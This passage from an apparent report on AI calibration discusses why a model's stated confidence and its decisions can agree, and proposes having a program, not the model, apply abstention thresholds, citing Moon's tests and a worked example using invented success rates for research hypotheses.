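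A model's words and actions can agree because both reflect how likely it is to stick with an answer, whether or not the answer is right. This is another reason to interpret the consistent decisions in Barkan and colleagues' experiment cautiously.

### Letting a program decide

If a model can estimate its chances of being right but doesn't adjust to the stakes, a developer can ask it only for the estimate and have a program apply the threshold. The program can first correct the estimate using past results, and it will never answer more often as the penalty for a mistake rises. In Moon's tests, this method beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50% when the correction was fitted on the same questions. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75%.

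For hypotheses, the program could use the signs of failure listed in the sample capability description. In that description's invented figures, ideas that extended a single paper succeeded 6% of the time and the others 40%. If the harm from sending a specialist a bad idea is a quarter of the benefit from sending a good one, an idea is worth sending when its chance of success is above 20%. The program would therefore discard the single-paper ideas and send the rest to the specialist, without asking the model how confident it was.
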